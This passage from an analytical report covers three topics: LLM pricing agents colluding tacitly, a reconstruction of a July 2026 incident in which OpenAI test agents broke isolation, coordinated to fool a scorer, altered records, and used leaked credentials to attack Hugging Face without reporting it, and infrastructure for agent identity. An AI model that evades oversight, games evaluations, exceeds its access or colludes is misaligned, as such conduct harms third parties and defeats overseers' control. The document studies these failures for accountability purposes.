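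The agents' notes sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the market to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this had a small effect, raising the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

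These results depend on the model, however. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level.

### Rivals that differ

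In these experiments, each agent mostly faced a copy of itself, but competing firms may buy different software, give it different goals and have different data. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with agents based on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, running each combination ten times. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. That fell to 10% when one agent was instructed to consider only the current period, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program left prices 2% to 8% above the competitive level, and the prices never settled. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

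Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, but their percentages make collusion look more fragile than it was. They compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table uses each market's own benchmarks, calculated from the study's demand formula. The last column shows how far prices moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

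| Patient sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

More than three sellers still weakens collusion, but five sellers priced about 15% above their competitive price, not 3%. The 15% figure uses the lowest price at the end of each run because the five-seller markets never settled. The perfect score for three sellers may be partly luck, because $2.00 is also a round number and exactly twice the cost.

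High prices were harder to disrupt with the more capable GPT-5-mini. In five runs per combination, two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. A patient and an impatient agent charged $2.00 on average, and a pair with unequal data charged $2.09. Differences between the agents lowered prices, as Keppo and colleagues predicted, but not nearly enough to restore competition.

Using models from different companies does not reliably reduce collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in four-firm markets, running every mix that gave each model an equal number of firms 20 times. When all four firms used the same model, Claude earned 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT earned none because its prices drifted above the level a monopolist would choose. On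 average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, though the market with one firm per model was. Gemini tended to start with high prices and draw its rivals' prices up. In mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it, and it responded to only about one in five new price cuts. A law that punished the firm leading a price rise would often miss the firms that profited most.

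### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

If Gemini usually doesn't punish a price cut, the threat in the collusion condition can't be the only thing keeping prices high. High prices may also come from a fixed habit or from a model's poor estimates of demand. Economists generally reserve "collusion" for prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare the rival's next moves with those in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so the cut should account for any difference, apart from some noise in the models' answers. Even a firm that only maximises its current profit lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut. A rival's response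 therefore counts as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the agent that made it.

When a rival cut its price, Q-learning programs punished it by cutting their own by 1.3 times as much, and the rival lost money. Of nine language-model pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

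Training could produce the same high price for different reasons. A small model trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep its price high. Two copies of this model charged about twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so a cut would have been profitable. The same small model learned to match price cuts when it was trained against a rival that often cheated. Two copies of this version charged the same high price, and a 10% cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

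Customers pay the same high price whether or not the agents punish price cuts, but the remedies differ. If the agents don't punish cuts, one firm can bring the price down and profit by switching to a more aggressive agent. If they do, that firm loses money and will probably switch back.

Tran and Yu trained only small models, forced a price cut for only one period, and did not test GPT-4, so they have not refuted Fish and colleagues. But their results weaken one part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that cared only about the current period and so had no reason to punish.

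### Petrol stations, and the case against the laboratory

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. According to Lee's summary of the 2024 version, where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after the second station adopted. That delay would fit programs that needed time to learn.

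Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should help a station whatever its neighbour does. But the data do not show how the programs worked or whether they punished price cuts. Both stations may also have bought the same software, whose supplier could have designed it to avoid price wars.

Sceptics have a good case that much of the collusion in laboratory experiments comes from the particular algorithm used. Lee cites several studies that trace it to programs that explored too little or never considered what other prices would have earned. In the broadest test, Bichler and colleagues paired each of seven standard learning methods with itself and with the others, in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB ended at competitive prices, as did five of the seven with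 it. On this evidence, a firm that picks an ordinary learning algorithm will most likely end up competing.

The same study also contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and named one price each period kept prices high even in this harsh market. Other agents received only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities for different prices. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards competition. Real firms choose between such arrangements based on cost and convenience, probably without knowing that the choice affects collusion.

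Other suggestive field evidence comes from a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But better pricing could raise markups without collusion. Speed alone can also raise them, according to work by Brown and MacKay that Lee cites. If one seller changes prices hourly and another weekly, the slower one knows its rival will respond to any cut almost at once, so it has less reason to cut. Both then charge more, even though neither is punishing the other.

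Algorithmic collusion can therefore no longer be dismissed as a product of unrealistic training times, but its cost to customers is still unknown. The experiments leave out new competitors, large buyers who bargain and managers who override the software. The petrol study includes all of these, but it covers one product in one country and software older than today's language models.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

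In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct. Plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, such as secret meetings, exchanges of confidential data, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

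The lawyer Donald Turner gave a practical reason for the rule in 1962. Suppose a court found two petrol stations guilty of tacit collusion. It could hardly order them to ignore prices they can see across the road, and if it told them what to charge, it would become a price regulator. An order to stop meeting to agree on prices is much easier to write and enforce.

European Union law covers slightly more conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU applies to agreements and to "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But the Court of Justice allows a firm to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Article 102, on abuse of dominance, can apply to several firms that dominate a market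 together, but an authority would have to prove both joint dominance and abuse.

Neither system lets a firm escape liability for a real cartel by blaming its software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control. The difficulty is finding anything to blame the firm for. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments exchanged no messages, and their instructions were only to seek profit. If two firms used such agents, an investigator who seized every document at both would find only two ordinary prompts and a record of public prices.

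Agents that can talk to each other leave better evidence of collusion. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes an auction simulation in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to. One seller proposed a common price for the next round and added "No undercutting". Messages like this resemble the evidence in an ordinary cartel case, but a court would still have to decide whether they bind the firms, which is a question of liability for agents in general.

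### RealPage and the new state laws

Most enforcement so far concerns competitors who use the same pricing service, an arrangement that a court can more easily treat as an agreement. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software based its recommendations on confidential lease data that competing landlords had shared with RealPage. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

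In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. RealPage's software would no longer be allowed to use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and the company could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement required a federal judge's approval. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed in October 2025 to pay over $141 million.

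Keppo and colleagues' experiment supports the focus on data, since prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's. But the settlement covers confidential data, while the agents in most of these experiments needed only each other's past prices, which many shops and websites display publicly.

Competitors that use the same pricing software without pooling confidential data are much harder to challenge in court. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), hotel guests complained that competing Las Vegas hotels had licensed the same pricing software. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licences did not restrain trade, because each hotel had bought the software independently and remained free to set its own prices.

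New York and California passed laws on pricing methods in October 2025. New York's, which took effect on 15 December, covers residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends prices to them. RealPage sued in November to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech. California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It applies to any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes cases under state law easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

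If two rival shops use the same language model, and it reads each shop's prices to advise the other, AB 325 might well count it as a shared pricing method. But the shops would break the law only if they also conspired or one party coerced another. If each shop asks its own agent for the highest long-run profit, as in the experiments, California law appears not to prohibit this. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* notes that language models add a complexity that operates through language itself instead of shared data infrastructure.

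### Changing and testing the agents

One simple remedy is to tell agents not to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' trials with GPT-5-mini, this lowered two patient agents' prices from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Garra's warning reduced the excess in price but did not eliminate it, and in *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment with external enforcement, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion. Firms have little reason to add such an instruction, and an authority cannot easily check that they have kept it.

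Garra had more success when he reduced the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay. This brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions. The design follows a model by the economist Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, but a fixed fine leaves it unchanged because the fine is the same however large the overcharge is. However, damages can deter only conduct that the law forbids, so unless the law changes, a firm whose agent colludes tacitly should expect to pay nothing.

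An authority could instead tell firms how to price. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, simulated markets where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Prices returned to the competitive level when the few largest firms had to use a best-response rule, which picks the output that earns the most given what rivals have just done and never gives up immediate profit to avoid provoking them. But the authority would need to know costs and demand well enough to check the calculation, and it would come close to the price regulation that Turner wanted to avoid.

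Software does weaken Turner's objection in another way, because an authority can examine a pricing program more thoroughly than a manager's mind. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut, and that authorities should test for them. Tran and Yu's forced price cut is such a test. Hartline and colleagues suggested a second approach in 2024, which uses a seller's records to estimate how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A large missed gain is a warning sign. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that if two sellers of identical goods both avoid such missed gains in the long run, their profits will be close to the competitive level.

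Neither the RealPage settlement nor the New York and California laws require pricing algorithms to be tested before use. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025 would let federal agencies demand reports on how firms' pricing algorithms work. Such reports would be a step towards outside checks, but they would not test the algorithms.

A useful test would need a realistic copy of the market, including rivals' agents that the firm can't obtain. It would also have to cover the whole setup in use, because the prompt, the data and the form of the answer all affect prices. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained agents, 12 charged that price instead of the one they had learned. A certificate could therefore be out of date as soon as someone edits the prompt.

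Confidential testing would at least fit the advice firms already receive. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that warns clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

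## Reconstructing what a thousand agents did: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left more than 70,000 messages and files that they had sent one another, and over a thousand transcripts of their reasoning and actions. Tacit collusion, by contrast, may leave investigators almost nothing to read. Nobody had approved the attack, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it in time to intervene, so the only oversight left was accountability after the fact.

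Two reports appeared on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by three outside researchers. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed the agents' conduct from records that OpenAI provided. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

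### From a shared channel to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the assigned flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

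On 8 July some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages. The main channel opened at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

The agents soon had a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check how they had got them. Much of their joint work went into trying to fool the scorer, and they hoped data stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next morning it found a weakness in the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging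 Face's servers. About 700 took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the servers' production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack weakened sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Some outside process probably ended their runs, but Wijk and colleagues could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

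Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* in late July, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. METR and Redwood later told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped, so the newer account is probably better but not certain.

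### An organisation that nobody designed

About ten hours after the channel opened, a new agent called PHASEONE[big] introduced itself. (OpenAI redacted the bracketed part of the name.) It had the same task as the agent that had opened the channel and a much larger computing budget, so the older agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. PHASEONE[big] then organized the effort to fool the scorer as several lines of work and gave hundreds of assignments to particular agents. During its active periods, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the channel.

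The agents that took these assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. But PHASEONE[big]'s share of assignments fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, and other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor who shut down PHASEONE[big] would probably have slowed the group but not stopped it.

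These agents made up their own rules, whereas people had to design the task claims and merge queues that coding agents use. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to call for work to cease. Shared files had owners. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto and then put a copy in place. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and promised not to interfere. Other agents used the rules less fairly, including one that announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

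A veto also prevented harm when an agent that had gained access to someone's email account asked the group whether it should write to a researcher to request private data. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Agents also took risks for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the rest. Others recruited volunteers by pressuring agents whose budgets had nearly run out. A penalty on a single agent can't deter much if that agent will accept it for the group's sake. But the evidence for such loyalty is mixed, because many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

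At least one agent declined to take part after noticing that another agent had apparently uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. It concluded, in the investigators' paraphrase, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." A second agent kept using stolen credentials but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Most agents that had doubts continued anyway. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

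None of them reported this to a person. Searches of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Developers could easily give agents an address for such reports, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used it.

### Hours, days and weeks

The table shows the agents' progress alongside that of the people who had to discover it. The times in July are in UTC and partly reconstructed.

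| Event | Date | Time since the main channel opened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 agents are using the channel | 9 July | 3 hours |
| PHASEONE[big] arrives and starts to hand out work | 9 July | 10 hours |
| Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | under 3 days |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face makes the attack public | 16 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents as the source | 20 July | 12 days |
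| METR and Redwood's investigators publish their report | 26 August | 7 weeks |

Seven weeks is quick for an inquiry, given that American regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings on the flash crash. But OpenAI was slow to start, because it took 12 days to learn that it had anything to investigate.

The agents were slow enough for a person to stop. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or about one every 12 seconds, far slower than Knight Capital's router. An engineer at OpenAI who understood what was happening on the morning of 11 July would have had hours to end the runs before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

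Staff had seen parts of the problem well before July. According to OpenAI, agents had built an earlier message board in May, and late that month an internal team noticed an agent using it and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out that service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

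OpenAI then fixed the flaw and replaced the service, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new channel a day later. The people in charge of incident response had not realized that the message board existed or understood why it mattered, although their colleagues had described it in June. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. More staff or faster software would not necessarily have helped, because the company already had the crucial fact and failed to pass it on.

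Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and it contacted the FBI. Forlini reports that OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials on 20 July, and realised the two incidents were the same when they learnt it had already done so.

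### More than anyone can read

The investigators had to work out what roughly 1,200 agents had done and why. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 583 hours to read all 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 15 weeks at 40 hours a week. Three people sharing the work would need almost five weeks. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because about 6,000 of the items are files and many of the messages are strings of abbreviations that make little sense without context.

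That context is in the transcripts, which are far longer. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, and many were several million tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words of ordinary English, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all. That is about 31 years of full-time work.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three two-day visits. They had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed other agents. The investigators themselves read the messages and passages that the agents picked out, along with a few random samples. The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of the model), which OpenAI supplied for free. That is about $300 per transcript, which is affordable after a serious incident.

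The greater difficulty is that these AI analysts were, in the investigators' words, "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, so checking their work required a lot of reading. Wijk and colleagues expect that errors remain.

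The analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the channel had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also warned that their analysts may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

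Agents had also altered some of the records, in at least 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

The most reassuring part of the investigation is its check of how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered. Instead of reading everything, Wijk and colleagues drew messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They began with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back to study a much fuller one. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and most of the others to a likely author.

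The check shows what outsiders can add even with limited access. Without it, the report would have described the attack from less than a third of the evidence. The check can't show whether the AI analysts understood what they read.

### The terms of access

OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned remedies worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked even its own researchers from using it.

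Critics argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. The company under investigation chose the scope, edited the result and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. Some thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they saw that the agents' coordination had begun before the period they could study in depth. Others asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model for the analysis, instead of one that had joined the attack.

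Wijk and colleagues defended the arrangement in the report, before these criticisms appeared. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

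This defence is fairly convincing about what the agents did. The findings are hardly flattering to OpenAI, and the company supplied more data when the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete. The critics have a stronger case about what OpenAI did. Holding OpenAI accountable means asking whether its staff should have stopped the test on 27 June and whether it was reasonable to restart it on 7 July. Only OpenAI's report covers those decisions, and the investigators did not see it before publication or have permission to verify it. Forlini notes that the report also omits the exact prompt the agents received.

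The regulators who reconstructed the flash crash and the failure at Knight Capital could demand records from the firms involved, but Wijk and colleagues could only request records. When they asked for a broader set of transcripts on 3 August, OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without it.

### Proposals for the next investigation

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation in late July, shortly before its staff arrived at OpenAI. It already had reason to expect more incidents, because its May report listed 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions.

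Under the proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, AI companies would keep a systematic log of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, then look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's remedies would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

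OpenAI's invitation put part of this into practice. The table compares the access that METR had asked for with what the investigators received.

| METR's proposal in July | The investigation in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with just over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
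| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators got most of the information they needed to describe the incident, but very little of what they needed to explain it. They call the investigation an excellent precedent, but under this kind of arrangement the company decides whether an investigation takes place. OpenAI has since promised to centralise and strengthen its incident response and to use more software to monitor agents as they work. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

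Some critics instead want a law requiring AI companies to admit neutral investigators after incidents above a certain severity. The investigators would have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. This would answer the objection that the company sets the terms.

Deciding when the duty begins would be harder. A plane crash is obvious, but OpenAI learnt of its incident four days after Hugging Face announced it. A threshold based on harm to others would have covered the July attack, but perhaps not the message board in May or the alarm on 27 June, when OpenAI could still have prevented the attack. A duty to log smaller incidents, as METR proposes, would leave investigators a record of those warnings if the staff who saw them recognised that they were worth recording.

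## Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

After the July attack, Hugging Face had nobody to sue or bill until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. An agent owns nothing, so a penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation, and someone has to be able to prove which one answers for the agent.

Deterrence weakens when that proof is uncertain. Suppose a careless agent would cause a $25,000 loss, and its owner could prevent it by spending $15,000 on better controls. If the owner is sure to pay for the loss, the controls are worth buying. But suppose tracing the loss to the owner requires records of four handovers, each of which survives 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four survive only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. The owner's expected payment falls to about $10,200, so an owner who thinks only about money will skip the controls. A court could restore the incentive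 by raising damages to about $61,000 whenever it finds the owner. That would fall hardest on owners who keep good records, and it would not deter owners whom nobody can find.

States have dealt with this problem before. Hadfield and Koh trace legal identity to the growth of trade and cities, when people began to deal with strangers. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames so it could tax and conscript people. In Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court.

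### A curtain order

Imagine a hotel manager asks a purchasing agent to buy new curtains for no more than $6,000. A software company sells the agent as a service and runs it on a language model from an AI developer. To save time, the agent creates a sub-agent and sends it to an online marketplace, but the sub-agent never receives the spending limit. It orders $60,000 worth of made-to-measure curtains from a small workshop, which cuts $25,000 worth of fabric before the hotel refuses to pay.

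The workshop starts with the marketplace, which sees only the software company's account, shared by thousands of customers' agents. The software company can identify the hotel if it kept its logs, but its contract makes customers responsible for supervising their agents. The manager can show that she set a $6,000 limit. The AI developer never saw the order. The sub-agent stopped existing when it finished the job, and the only record of why it ignored the limit may have been lost.

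Everyone has a plausible excuse, so the loss stays with the workshop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, calls this kind of problem the legal attribution gap. It lists six questions the law must be able to answer about everything an agent does, including whom it acts for and who pays if it causes harm. It also quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which warns investors that the company may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

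The curtain order loses two pieces of information. The shared account hides who the buyer is, and the handover to the sub-agent leaves out what the buyer allowed. Even if the workshop learned the hotel's name, it would not know whether the hotel had authorised a $60,000 order.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

Much AI safety research aims to make agents behave better. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that safety also requires systems outside the agents, just as road safety takes traffic lights and roundabouts as well as trained drivers. They use the term agent infrastructure for the external technical systems and shared protocols that shape how agents deal with institutions and each other. The table applies their nine types of infrastructure to the curtain order.

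| Function | Tool | Possible use in the curtain order |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the sub-agent to the hotel |
| Attribution | Certification | Gives the workshop a checked claim about the agent, for example that a person reviews large orders |
| Attribution | Agent ID | Gives the sub-agent its own number, linked to the agent that created it |
| Interaction | Agent channel | Sends agents' orders by a separate route, where the marketplace can insist on an ID |
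| Interaction | Oversight layer | Holds the $60,000 order until the manager approves it |
| Interaction | Communication protocol | Passes the spending limit to the sub-agent in a fixed format |
| Interaction | Commitment device | Places a deposit with a third party before the workshop cuts any fabric |
| Response | Incident reporting | Lets the workshop's own agent report the order |
| Response | Rollback | Cancels the order |

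An oversight layer helps the first hotel that installs one, even if no other business does, but an agent ID does little good until many sellers recognise it. Rollbacks also help early users, though they cannot reverse some actions, such as cutting fabric. Chan and colleagues warn that easy cancellation would give owners less reason to watch their agents. They suggest insurance with a deductible, which would leave part of the cost with the owner.

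A certificate's reliability depends on the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. If a certifier does no real checks, untrustworthy sellers can buy its certificate, and they have the most reason to do so.

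Incident reporting would allow for reports from agents, because an agent that receives a suspicious order from another agent sees things that the sender's developer never will. But agents can produce convincing false reports in large numbers, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reported it to a person.

### An ID, a credential and a way to cancel them

A credential is a signed digital statement of what its holder may do. The signature lets software check who issued the statement and whether anyone has altered it. Combining the designs of Chan and colleagues and Blycha and colleagues, the hotel's purchase could work like this:

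1. The hotel proves its legal identity to a trusted intermediary, such as a public registry. The intermediary issues an ID for this particular running copy of the agent and keeps the link to the hotel on file.
2. The hotel signs a credential that lets the agent spend up to $6,000 on furnishings until Friday.
3. The agent creates the sub-agent. The sub-agent receives its own ID, filed under the first agent's, and a credential derived from the first agent's. A derived credential can narrow the original permissions but never widen them.
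4. The sub-agent presents its ID and credential to the workshop's software, which follows the signatures back and asks whether the hotel has cancelled anything. The software then rejects the order because $60,000 is over the limit.
5. Both sides save a signed record of the check.
6. If the hotel cancels the first agent's credential, the sub-agent's credential stops working too.

Limiting each credential does not limit total spending. If the agent creates ten sub-agents and gives each of them the full $6,000 allowance, the hotel can end up owing $60,000 without any sub-agent exceeding its limit. To cap the total, either the agent has to divide the budget among them or the intermediary has to keep a running total that every seller checks.

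Cancelling a credential also takes effect only when a seller next checks it. To avoid checking on every order, a seller might reuse a result for five minutes. An agent that places an order every ten seconds could then place 30 more after the hotel had cancelled its credential.

Each part reveals something different about the principal. From an ID alone, the workshop can tell only whether it has dealt with this agent before. A credential can reveal more than the hotel would like, because a seller who sees the $6,000 limit knows how much it can charge. The intermediary could instead answer only yes or no to a proposed price, but a seller could still work out the limit by asking about several prices.

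The workshop needs to know the hotel's name only if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that the intermediary could disclose the name only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. However, every cancellation check shows the intermediary which agent is dealing with which seller, and when.

### What is in use in 2026

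Many of the technical parts already exist. Blycha and colleagues list the Model Context Protocol (revised in July 2026), which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different organisations exchange messages. Agents can also use OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to an account without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can verify. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets companies manage their agents' identities.

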